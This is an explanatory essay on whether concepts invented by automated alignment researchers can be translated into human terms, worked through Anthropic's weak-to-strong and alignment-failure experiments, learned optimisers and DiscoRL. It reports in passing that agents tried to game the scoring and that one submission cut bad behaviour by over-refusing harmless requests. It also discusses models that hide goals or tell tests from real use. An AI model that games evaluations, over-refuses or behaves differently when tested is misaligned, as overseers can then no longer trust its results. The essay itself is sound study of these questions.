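# Translating AI-invented alignment concepts into human concepts

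## What it means for an idea to have no human counterpart

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and keep doing so as the systems become more capable. Until a few years ago people did practically all of this research, but AI agents now do a growing part of it. These agents are language models that use tools, can write and run code, and can work through many steps without a person approving each one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the term "automated alignment researcher" (AAR) for an agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human direction. Because AARs look for methods on their own, they may find some based on ideas no person has had, and people will still have to decide whether to rely on those methods.

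Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI* (September 2026). "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Alignment is only part of the work this figure covers, and safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power in a sample week of July. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), people keep an advantage for now in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

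Some researchers want to take this much further. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes their plan. Developers build agents that can do experimental alignment work and confirm that these agents are not covertly pursuing a goal of their own. The agents then help gather evidence about whether the next, more capable generation is safe. That generation does the same for its successor, and people delegate more of the research with each generation.

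In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says the main reason to automate alignment research is that human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI labour speeds up the building of powerful systems while safety work still depends on people, the safety work will probably come too late. He distinguishes AI that does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts from "hand-off", the point after which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring the safety or quality of the research. Before hand-off, people must be able to evaluate the agents' work, and Carlsmith treats the difficulty of doing so as a potentially fundamental barrier even when the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

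Some kinds of alignment work are harder to evaluate than others. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research, where an agent designs and runs experiments towards a given aim; conceptual research, which concerns what the aim should be and how to measure it; and direct work to make one particular system better aligned. An agent doing empirical research can often measure its progress, but conceptual research has no comparable signal. Its purpose is also to produce new concepts, so the strangest ideas may well turn up where there is no score to judge them by.

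### Concepts, latent variables and features

A concept here means a distinction that a mind or model uses to sort cases and to predict or act. A cook who presses avocados and puts the hard ones back has a concept of ripeness, even if she can't define it. An ontology is all the concepts through which a mind or model describes the world. A medieval physician's ontology included four bodily humours but not bacteria. Teaching him the word "bacteria" alone would not have given him the concept, because he had nothing to connect the word to.

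Many concepts refer to things that nobody observes directly. A doctor infers influenza from a fever, a cough and aching limbs. In statistical terms, influenza is a latent variable, something unobserved that a model uses to explain the observed data.

Researchers look for concepts inside an AI system by examining its internal activity. A neural network, the kind of program behind a language model, turns its input into long lists of numbers, layer by layer. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that researchers treat as one unit, such as one that grows strong whenever a text is about Paris. The network may not use every pattern that researchers find, so *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) calls an internal structure a representation only if it tracks some regularity across a range of contexts and takes part in the network's computation.

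Translating a machine's concept means explaining it well enough that a person can apply it correctly to new cases. A label that sounds right, or a description that fits the examples already examined, does not meet this standard until a person has used it correctly on cases they had not seen.

### Three things that "alien" can mean

Writers on AI use the word "alien" freely. Pierucci and colleagues point out that they sometimes mean a system has an unfamiliar mix of abilities, and sometimes that its goals are unlike ours. People could still describe such abilities and goals in ordinary words. Writers who apply the word to ideas conflate three further cases, which call for quite different remedies.

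The mildest case is the unthought-of idea, which people would probably not have had but understand once somebody states it. Suitcases and wheels had both existed for generations before wheeled suitcases became common, yet travellers didn't need a long explanation of them. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) try to search for such ideas systematically. Their "alien space of science" consists of research directions that fit existing knowledge but that existing researchers are unlikely to propose. They remark that "in hindsight such ideas may look obvious".

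Their method turns both halves of that definition into numbers. Starting from 16,068 papers on large language models, they use a language model to extract short statements of technique and group the recurring ones into 273 "idea atoms", so that each paper becomes a small set of atoms. A network then learns from these sets to predict each atom from the ones before it. The coherence of a candidate set S is the average log-probability that the network gives to its atoms:

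C(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ log p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

A high value means that the atoms look as though they could belong in one paper. A second model compares S with the past work of 39,791 authors. It scores availability, A(S), as the median similarity between S and the authors who match it best. Using the median keeps a single prolific generalist from making a combination count as available when no wider group of researchers is near it. Unavailability U(S) is simply −A(S). After putting coherence and unavailability on a common scale (the z-scores below), Artiles and colleagues rank candidates by

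F(S) = (1 − β) · z_C(S) + β · z_U(S)

where β runs from 0 to 1 and sets how far the search moves away from what the community would think of anyway. At 0 it picks the most paper-like combinations. At 1 it picks the least available ones, often at the cost of making sense. They settle on 0.7, score all 3,353,896 possible sets of three atoms, and have a language model write the winners up as readable proposals.

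Those atoms all come from human papers, and each has a plain description. The method can combine them in surprising ways, but it cannot produce an atom that people lack. "Unavailable" also means unavailable to researchers who publish on language models, and a biologist might find the same proposal routine. Artiles and colleagues call their availability score a lower bound, since researchers can conceive of more than they publish.

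A concept too long to grasp, by contrast, has a complete description, but no person could hold that description in mind and use it. For example, a spam filter might give each of fifty thousand words a weight and add up the weights of the words in a message. Anyone can print the full list and understand each line, but nobody could read it through and then sort new messages at a glance as the filter does.

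Pierucci and colleagues give a counting argument for why descriptions can become so long. In a real computer, a network's internal state can take only some finite number N of values. Any way of dividing those states into two groups is a possible distinction, so there are 2ᴺ of them. Even a toy system of ten on-off switches has 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible distinctions, a number with 309 digits. In principle, one could specify any distinction by listing the states on one side, but for a network of realistic size the list would be far too long for scientists to work with. The argument shows only how many distinctions are possible. Most are arbitrary divisions that no network would ever track, and the count can't be used to estimate how many of the distinctions a trained network does use lack a short description. Pierucci and colleagues leave that question to experiment.

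An inexpressible concept would be one that no human description could convey, however long. The usual comparison is explaining colour to somebody blind from birth. That person can learn that ripe tomatoes are red, learn the wavelengths involved, and even sort tomatoes with a device that reads the colour aloud, yet arguably still lack something that sighted people have. The philosopher Thomas Nagel similarly argued that a person could know every objective fact about a bat and still be unable to imagine its experience. Pierucci and colleagues use Nagel's bat only as an analogy, because their claim is about what a system can distinguish, not what it experiences.

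Lacking a word is a much smaller problem than lacking a concept. Russian has separate basic words for lighter blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*), while English has one basic word for both. An English speaker can still see the difference and learn to use the two Russian words.

Whether any AI model contains an inexpressible concept is an open question. Pierucci and colleagues, who call a model's distinctions without an adequate human counterpart xeno-representations, use a counting argument to prove that some possible distinctions escape every finite description. The proof treats the network as having infinitely many internal states. They acknowledge that for the finite networks people actually build, the difficulty becomes one of length and complexity. For those networks, the argument supports only the existence of concepts whose descriptions are too long to grasp. Showing that a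 concept is inexpressible would require a further argument that a person could have the complete list of cases and still not have the concept.

Anthropic's phrase "alien science" can apply to all three cases. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses it for a possible future in which the models' ideas have become much harder to verify, or corrupt in ways that people struggle to catch. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the same experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect hard-to-verify ideas to emerge eventually if developers reward agents only for outcomes. Research would then be "merely hill-climbing", meaning raising a score without understanding why it rises.

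Alien science, in Anthropic's sense, is work that people cannot check, which can happen for mundane reasons. A simple idea would qualify if it rested on ten thousand experiments that nobody had time to rerun, but an inexpressible concept might not qualify if it came with a short, decisive test.

### Recipe, reason and limits

Suppose an AAR produces a training technique that scores well. A person may understand its recipe (the steps to carry out), the reason it works, and its limits (the conditions under which it will stop working or do harm). But people often understand some of these without the others.

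Aspirin is a good example. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and chemists knew how to make it and doctors how to prescribe it. Nobody knew why it worked until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. Doctors had learned some of its limits long before then. In 1938, they looked into patients' stomachs and saw that aspirin could damage the lining. They missed another limit until the early 1980s, when studies linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Researchers had not predicted this link from the mechanism Vane discovered, and found it only by comparing sick children with others.

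The same separation can occur in a technique that an AAR invents. Any engineer can follow the one-line recipe "keep only the training examples on which this internal pattern is strong", yet the pattern might stand for something nobody can name, which would leave the concept untranslated. An idea that people simply hadn't thought of may instead have a reason that everybody finds convincing and limits that nobody has looked for. The recipe is easier to get than the reason or the limits, because an agent has to write working code to get a score at all, though there may be a great deal of it. Being able to rerun the code is therefore weak evidence that anyone understands the technique.

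For alignment, a technique's limits matter most. Doctors learned aspirin's limits from patients who came to harm, and could then change their advice. Alignment researchers cannot count on doing the same because, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, they cannot safely put an advanced system where it could cause serious harm and wait to see what it does. Instead they rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty evaluations, tests on weaker models and readings of internal activity. A technique might make a model honest in every available test and fail once the model is more capable, or once it can tell a test from real use. Knowing the technique's recipe and its test score would not tell researchers whether the good result will carry over. Knowing why the technique works would help if it showed which conditions the technique depends on, though aspirin suggests that it would not reveal all of them.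 A mistake could also spread, since a model that people wrongly judged safe would help judge its successor.

Trial and error can still help. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes measuring the success of alignment research as enormously challenging, but notes that researchers already have tests for common failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Developers can find such failures, try a fix and test again. Carlsmith thinks that much empirical alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. That seems right for failures that developers can observe and repair. But if the first serious failure might be irreversible, someone has to know the technique's limits before developers deploy the system.

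## What automated alignment researchers have invented so far

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which a team of automated alignment researchers (AARs) worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to train systems more capable than themselves. The strong model may already have learned most of what it needs from predicting ordinary text, in which case even faulty labels can be enough to show it which task to do. If it merely copied the labels, it would also copy the weak model's mistakes.

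Wen and colleagues ran the experiment with two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the student had four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies to a question was better. They also built two more tasks, checking maths solutions and checking computer code, and set them aside to test whether a method would work on other tasks.

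They scored each method by performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60 per cent of cases right, the ceiling is 80 per cent and the student gets 75 per cent, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 available points, which is a PGR of 0.75. A student at 55 per cent, worse than its teacher, would score −0.25.

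Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97. With the teacher and ceiling from the example above, the student would score 64.6 per cent at the researchers' PGR and 79.4 per cent at the agents'. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

Each agent had its own workspace, access to a shared forum for findings, and a server that returned the PGR of anything the agent submitted. Each was given a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. When Wen and colleagues left out the starting directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar approaches and made much less progress.

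The comparison with people is loose, because the two researchers were tuning published methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also ask for a score as often as they liked over hundreds of hours, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test, which probably accounts for some of the 0.97. Agents in this experiment and in a later one also tried to game the scoring, and the researchers threw out the entries they caught.

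Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail:

| Method | PGR | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| CCS + Evolution Strategy | 0.93 | Finds a pattern in the strong model's internal activity that seems to separate better answers from worse ones, gives more weight to teacher labels that agree with it, then adjusts the model by random trial until its verdicts are confident and don't depend on which answer comes first |
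| EM Posterior | 0.78 | Estimates how often the teacher errs on each kind of example and corrects the labels accordingly |
| Overlap Density | 0.75 | Ranks the training examples by four signals and trains on the top half |
| MDL Curriculum | 0.68 | Trains first on the half of the examples that the teacher is surest about, then on all of them |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Measures how far the model's error on each example falls during a trial run, and softens the labels where it hardly falls |

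They consider most of the agents' ideas intuitive and simple, but call some "alien" and give Overlap Density as the example. The method that reached 0.97 is not among the five described, so the descriptions don't show whether the best result relies on anything strange.

### Overlap Density, the "alien" example

Overlap Density is a filter. It leaves the training procedure alone and decides which half of the teacher's labelled examples the student will train on. It starts by running every example through the untrained strong model and recording the model's internal activity as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Examples that the model represents in similar ways have embeddings that lie close together. The method then computes four signals for each example:

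1. **Predictability.** How well a simple statistical model can predict the teacher's label from the embedding. The simple model never fits on the example it is predicting, so it can't succeed by memorising.
2. **Agreement.** The share of the example's nearest neighbours that have the same teacher label.
3. **Crowding.** How close those nearest neighbours are.
4. **Uncertainty.** How near the teacher's uncertainty about the example is to a preferred level.

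The first signal makes sense because when the teacher labels one example differently from a cluster of similar ones, that label is more likely to be a mistake. The second, crowding, favours typical examples over unusual ones.

The uncertainty signal depends on entropy, a standard measure of how undecided a prediction is. If the teacher gives probability p to one answer and 1 − p to the other, the entropy is

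H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

measured in units called nats. It is 0 when the teacher is certain and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the teacher is split 50–50. Overlap Density gives the highest marks at half the maximum, about 0.35 nats, where the teacher gives 89 per cent to one answer and 11 per cent to the other. An example loses marks as the entropy moves away from 0.35 in either direction.

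To put the signals on a common scale, the method converts each one to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the example lies above or below the average. It then adds them up with weights:

score = z(predictability) + w₂ · z(agreement) + w₃ · z(crowding) + w₄ · z(uncertainty)

Finally, it keeps the highest-scoring half of the examples, balanced between the two possible labels, and trains the student on the teacher's labels for that half.

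Two invented examples use invented weights of 1 for agreement and 0.5 for each of the last two signals. In one, somebody asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. The teacher is 88 per cent sure that the first answer is better, and nine of the ten nearest neighbours have the same label. In the other, somebody asks for a poem about a lighthouse. The teacher is 99 per cent sure, but only four of the ten nearest neighbours have the same label.

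| Signal | Weight | Carpet question | Lighthouse poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 1 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Agreement | 1 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Crowding | 0.5 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Uncertainty | 0.5 | +1.0 | −0.8 |
| **Score** | | **+3.2** | **−2.7** |

The student would almost certainly train on the carpet question and not the poem, even though the teacher was more confident about the poem. One of the methods the two researchers tuned does nearly the opposite and trains on the labels the teacher is most confident about.

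Each of the four signals is easy to understand. If any part of the method is foreign, it is the way it combines them. The published pseudocode gives no reason for adding these four together and no values for the weights. A short comment justifies the target uncertainty by saying that a very confident label may come from a shortcut and a very uncertain one is noise. That is a fair reason to avoid both extremes, but it doesn't explain why the target should be 89 per cent confidence. This corresponds to half the maximum entropy, which is a round number only on the entropy scale. Somebody who thought in terms of confidence might have chosen 75 per cent, the midpoint between 50 and 100 per cent, which is about 0.56 nats. That would have selected a somewhat different set of examples. An engineer could already run Overlap Density, but would have little guidance on how to change the target if the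 next teacher were badly overconfident.

The name and part of the idea also have a human precedent. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) used "overlap density" for the proportion of examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the weak teacher can use, and a hard pattern, which only the strong student can use. Suppose a weak spam filter flags messages only for the word "lottery", while a stronger one can also detect a forged sender address. The weak filter will correctly label messages that contain both. The stronger filter can learn from those labels that forged addresses go with spam, and it can then catch forged messages that never mention a lottery. In the paper's simulation, adding such overlapping examples hardly changed the teacher but greatly improved the student.

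Shin and colleagues find the overlapping examples by first setting aside those on which the teacher has low confidence, since these probably contain only the hard pattern. They then look among the rest for the examples most similar to these. The agents' method also uses the teacher's confidence and the similarity between examples, but it has no step for finding the hard-only cases, so the human explanation doesn't directly apply. Perhaps a teacher tends to be fairly sure but not certain when both patterns are present. If so, the odd preference for 89 per cent would be a rough way of finding overlap. One could test this guess by checking whether the two methods select the same examples. Wen and colleagues don't cite the earlier paper or say whether the agents drew on it.

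Overlap Density is at most an idea that people hadn't thought of, and one group had already thought of something closely related. People know the full procedure and part of the reason for it. Its limits are less clear because neither of Anthropic's accounts gives results for Overlap Density by name on any other task.

### EM Posterior and the value of a reason

EM Posterior scored almost the same, 0.78, but follows textbook probability. It treats the correct label as a hidden variable and the teacher's label as noisy evidence of it. "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between estimating the hidden variables and re-estimating the model that links them to the data.

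The method first prompts the untrained strong model to judge which answer in each pair is better, using several wordings and both orders, so three wordings give six readings. The average gives a starting probability that answer A is better, and the spread shows how stable the judgment is. The method then estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example. It has no correct answers to compare against, so it looks for the error rates that would make the teacher's labels most probable.

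Bayes' rule combines the two sources. Suppose the strong model's opinion makes it 80 per cent likely that A is better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is good at this kind of example, it might pick B 90 per cent of the time when B is better and 10 per cent of the time when A is. The probability that A is better then falls to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

If the teacher is poor at this kind of example, and picks B 55 per cent of the time when B is better and 40 per cent when A is, the probability only falls to

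(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.55) ≈ 0.74

So the method overrides the teacher's labels when they are estimated to be unreliable and follows them when they are estimated to be reliable. It trains the student on these corrected probabilities, uses the student's improved predictions to re-estimate the teacher's reliability, and repeats the cycle once.

Because people know why this method should work, they can also predict when it should fail. If the strong model's initial predictions carry little information, the method has little to correct the labels with. If the strong model and the teacher share a bias, their agreement on a wrong label will look like evidence that the label is correct.

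The first of these problems seems to have occurred when Wen and colleagues tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's infrastructure for training commercial models. The best configuration improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. They traced the failure to the base model, whose initial preferences on the commercial data were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked it only for a one-token choice between A and B, and suspect that letting it reason first would have produced better preferences. Anthropic's news post describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify the method as EM Posterior, which scored well below the best method's 0.97, so the best method may never have been tested on the production infrastructure.

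If Overlap Density had failed in the same way, the researchers would have had four signals, three weights and a target to adjust, and much less idea where to start. The clear reason behind EM Posterior therefore has practical value, even though the method's PGR was only 0.03 higher. An agent that looks only at PGR has no incentive to prefer the method that people can diagnose. Wen and colleagues make the related point about research taste that modelling the probability that each label is correct may sound elegant but can lose to a simpler method in practice.

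### Complexity, transfer and the warning about alien science

Agents searching by score might stack up tricks until nobody can follow the result. To track this, Wen and colleagues had Claude rate the code's complexity, and they counted the lines in the code and in a pseudocode summary. Complexity rose with PGR at first, then stayed nearly level while PGR kept climbing.

This is some reassurance about the risk of concepts too long to grasp, at least over 800 hours of search, but it is little evidence about whether the concepts will be familiar. Wen and colleagues single out Overlap Density as alien, though it fits on a page, while the method that scored 0.93 trains sixteen copies of the student, each in several stages, and pools their answers. A patient reader can follow a long chain of familiar steps, but may find nothing further to understand in a short formula with an unexplained constant.

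Wen and colleagues tested how well two of the methods transferred from chat to maths and coding, adjusting only their numerical settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, where its score was still about double that of the human-tuned methods. The second reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much weaker for code than for maths. Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents tend to find ideas that exploit features of the particular data and models they worked with.

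Wen and colleagues also judge that the ideas "remain understandable to humans" for now. The methods use signals that researchers already know, such as how a model's error changes during training or whether its answers are consistent, and the team spent far less time understanding and verifying the methods than it would have spent inventing them. This is the impression of the specialists who built the system, and they don't report a test in which readers learned a method and then predicted where it would fail. Such a test would be better evidence that people understand a method's limits.

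Anthropic's warning about an alien science concerns later agents. As a remedy, Wen and colleagues suggest legibility training, which would also reward agents for work that others can follow. The experiment shows why rewarding only outcomes might lead to alien science, since PGR includes no penalty for replacing EM Posterior with a formula that nobody could explain. The experiment doesn't show how soon that would happen, or whether such formulas would score higher.

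### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Anthropic moved from a stand-in problem to faults that models actually show. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AARs ten such faults to fix, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training). Bowkis and colleagues had argued that automated researchers are dangerous mainly on tasks where flawed human judgement would let their errors through, and Chen and colleagues wanted to judge fixes by public tests rather than opinions.

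For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then proposed methods in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method trained a small open model, of roughly two to seven billion parameters, for about half an hour on a single graphics processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks for that failure. On each benchmark, it measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed:

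gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This fraction has the same form as PGR, with a perfect score as the ceiling. The overall result was the geometric mean of the fractions (for three benchmarks, the cube root of their product), so a method scored zero if there was any benchmark it didn't improve. The agents could not use a stronger model to write the training data, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

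The share of the gap closed by the winning methods ranged from 26 per cent for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). Deception was near the top, at 82 per cent. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

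Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the failures. The researchers averaged two and a half years in AI safety, had each published on at least one of the ten failures, and had up to eight hours per idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that the best human idea for sycophancy closed 12 per cent of the gap, while the agents closed 26 per cent. For jailbreaks, it reports 10 per cent for the best human idea and 67 per cent for the agents. For deception, it reports 20 per cent for the human proposals and an average of 85 per cent over several runs for the agents.

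This comparison favors the agents, because the researchers submitted their ideas once and never saw a result, while a team of agents tried about 150 methods and kept the best. Luck also inflates the highest of 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't present the result as a direct contest. The content of the methods is a better guide to whether the agents had ideas that people lack.

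### What the winning methods contained

The automated researchers proposed 1,601 methods, which mostly combined known ways of training with known ways of making and filtering data. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 per cent used a standard approach, training the model on pairs of better and worse responses. The researchers had read a survey of the literature before they began, which may help to explain why they stayed close to known methods.

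Agent-invented methods can be close to human ones. The best human method for reducing deception was to find facts that the model knows, put it under pressure to deny them, and train it to answer as it would without the pressure. The agents' best method, "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing", has the same core. Its main addition is a set of matched pairs. In one example, the model has to continue a passage claiming that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and in its partner the passage says Canberra. The model learns to correct the first passage and continue the second. Since everything else in the pair is identical, the model can't succeed by contradicting whatever it reads.

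This method also shows that someone can have a clear account of a technique without knowing whether it is true. Chen and colleagues required every agent to write a short paper before training, describing the method and its motivation. A monitoring model then compared the paper with the code and rejected any method whose description left out an important detail or didn't match the code. This gives people good grounds to trust the description of the method. But the motivation is a prediction that the agent made before seeing any results, and the monitor couldn't confirm it. In the deception paper, the agent claimed that the matched pairs would force the model to respond to whether a statement is true. But the pairs came from a fixed list of about fifty facts, and the model could have memorised which statements to correct. Its improvement on an unseen benchmark is evidence against pure memorisation,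 but doesn't establish what it learned.

For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues went further and tested which parts of the winning method mattered. This method used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes, to push a copy of the model away from flattery. The original model then learned to match the steered copy's probabilities for each next word. The researchers reran the search with some of these ingredients forbidden. When agents could only train a model to imitate finished text, the best method closed 4.5 per cent of the gap. The best method closed 18.7 per cent when they could also match word probabilities, and 26.4 per cent with no restrictions. Most of the gain seems to come from matching probabilities, and much of the rest from steering. Each figure comes from a single search on one small model, but this is more than anyone has published about why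 Overlap Density works.

Chen and colleagues measured novelty by asking several Claude models, with access to web search, whether a researcher would predictably have come up with each method. The agents' winning methods for sycophancy and power seeking scored 39 and 42 out of 100 for novelty, which was not noticeably higher than the 36 and 41 for human ideas. When the researchers accepted only methods that a judge rated as surprising, the winners' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66, and their benchmark scores matched or beat those of the original winners.

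The surprising methods had less consistent results in Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour in another. The new method for reducing power-seeking was much safer than the original winner. The new method for reducing sycophancy was worse than the original winner and barely better than no training, despite its higher benchmark score. Two cases can't establish a general rule, and something that surprises Claude might not surprise a person. But agents can evidently produce less predictable methods on demand, and a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee that such a method will work well in open conversation.

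Complexity followed a different course than in the spring experiment. Claude Sonnet 5 rated each short paper's complexity from 1, for a single standard training step, to 100, for six or more interacting parts over several stages. The ratings rose over time for all ten failures. Later methods also scored higher, so complexity and scores rose together, but the link weakened or reversed when Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage of a search. Agents may have added parts simply because they were building on one another's code. If so, people could remove some of that complexity with little loss in performance, though nobody has shown this by simplifying the winning methods.

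The researchers know about the methods' limits mostly from the checks they thought to run. Their test for lost abilities could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, and all ten winning methods lowered the model's score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. In a separate week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. The highest-scoring submission reached 48 on the combined measure, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it refused harmless requests too readily. The best submission they accepted scored about 22. They had expected agents to find that shortcut and had prepared a test for it.

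## Machine-found methods that people tried to explain afterwards

Chen and colleagues made every agent describe its method before training began. Other kinds of search produce a working method without explaining why it works, so researchers have to look for the explanation themselves. They have tried to explain several machine-found methods, most of which predate AARs, with very uneven success.

### Learned optimisers

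An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a network's parameters during training. At each step it receives a gradient, a list of numbers showing which way to move each parameter to reduce the error, and it sets how far to move them. Most optimisers use a short formula that people designed. A learned optimiser replaces the formula with a small neural network, which researchers train to make other networks learn faster.

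Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and Metz (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained learned optimisers from scratch on four different tasks and then examined how they worked. They found four behaviours:

- momentum, which keeps the parameters moving in a direction that recent steps have favoured
- gradient clipping, which limits the effect of an unusually large gradient
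- learning-rate schedules, which change the step size over the course of training
- learning-rate adaptation, which adjusts the step size to local conditions

Engineers had been using all of these for years. Clipping is perhaps the easiest to picture, because a plot of the optimiser's step size against gradient size flattens out as the gradients grow.

This is mildly encouraging, since a search that started from scratch arrived at ideas people already had. But analysts are much more likely to recognise a mechanism that already has a name, and an unfamiliar one might look like noise on the same plots.

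### DiscoRL and its 600 unnamed predictions

DiscoRL, a more ambitious case, is a rule for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. A team at Google DeepMind found it by automated search. In *disco rl*, a summary of their *Nature* paper, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) contrast the rule, which is a neural network, with traditional rules, which people can write down as equations.

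It helps to start with an ordinary rule. Suppose an agent playing a video game predicts that it will score 10 more points. It makes a move, scores 1 point, and now predicts 12 more. A standard rule such as DQN, an older DeepMind algorithm, discounts the later prediction slightly (here by a factor of 0.99) and adds the point just scored:

target = 1 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.88

The rule then adjusts the agent's network so that the first prediction moves from 10 towards 12.88. Using a later prediction to correct an earlier one is called bootstrapping. The number means "expected future score" because somebody chose a formula that gives it that meaning.

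DiscoRL agents still predict their future score, but they also output 600 numbers that nobody has assigned a meaning. A second network, the meta-network, sets the targets for these numbers. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, describes it as a teacher that reads the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, then produces the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should have had. The agent's network moves towards those targets. At first the meta-network's weights are random, so its targets are useless and the 600 numbers mean nothing.

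The search improves the meta-network by working backwards from the agents' rewards. Let θ stand for an agent's parameters, η for the meta-network's parameters, and L for the distance between the agent's outputs and its targets. One learning step of size α gives the agent new parameters:

θ′ = θ − α · ∂L(θ, η)/∂θ

Because the targets depend on η, so does θ′. If J(θ′) is the reward that the updated agent earns, the chain rule gives the effect of a small change to the meta-network:

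dJ/dη = (dJ/dθ′) · (dθ′/dη)

This quantity is the meta-gradient, though the real calculation applies the same principle through a series of learning steps. Oh and colleagues ran a large population of agents, each in its own environment and all learning from one shared meta-network, and repeatedly adjusted the meta-network in the direction that would have raised the agents' rewards. According to Gaspard, the largest search used 2,048 of Google's specialised processor cores for 60 hours. Each adjustment is based only on the fact that slightly different weights would have earned more reward, so the search never produces an explanation of why they would.

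Oh and colleagues first searched on 57 Atari games and found a rule called Disco57. They tested it on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. They then added both sets to the search to produce Disco103. They tried both rules on three games that neither search had used: the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on a number of these benchmarks. The rule improved as they added more varied environments, and it worked for agents with many more parameters than those in the search.

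In Gaspard's much smaller test, Disco103 beat DQN on two of six tasks and lost on the other four. The agents were small, trained for four million steps, and worked from short lists of numbers instead of images. DeepMind's Atari agents trained for 200 million steps, so Gaspard's test doesn't contradict the original results, but it suggests that someone choosing a rule for a small project shouldn't rely on them.

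### What people learned about the rule

Oh and colleagues examined the unnamed predictions and found that they had come to contain information about events moderately far ahead, including large rewards and the future entropy of the agent's policy, which measures how random its choice of actions will be. An ordinary prediction of future score covers the rewards but not the entropy. Having an agent predict its own policy entropy is probably an idea that people had not thought of.

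This is only a partial translation. It doesn't give the meaning of each of the 600 numbers or explain how the meta-network turns them into targets, so a reader could not use it to work out what target the rule would set for a new stretch of play. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, credits the original analysis with explaining what Disco57's predictions represent and how it uses bootstrapping, but calls Disco103's use of its learning history a "black box". The rule's memory lasts as long as an agent is learning, so the rule can respond to the same experience differently at different stages.

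Luo studied this memory by interfering with it. In one experiment, agents played Catch, a simple game of catching a falling object, with the rewards multiplied by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. With the memory working normally, agents learned well across the whole range. When Luo reset it to zero after every update, they learned well only if the factor was at least 1. The memory evidently helps the rule cope with small rewards in Catch. In a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, though, agents coped with all five reward sizes Luo tried even when the memory was reset.

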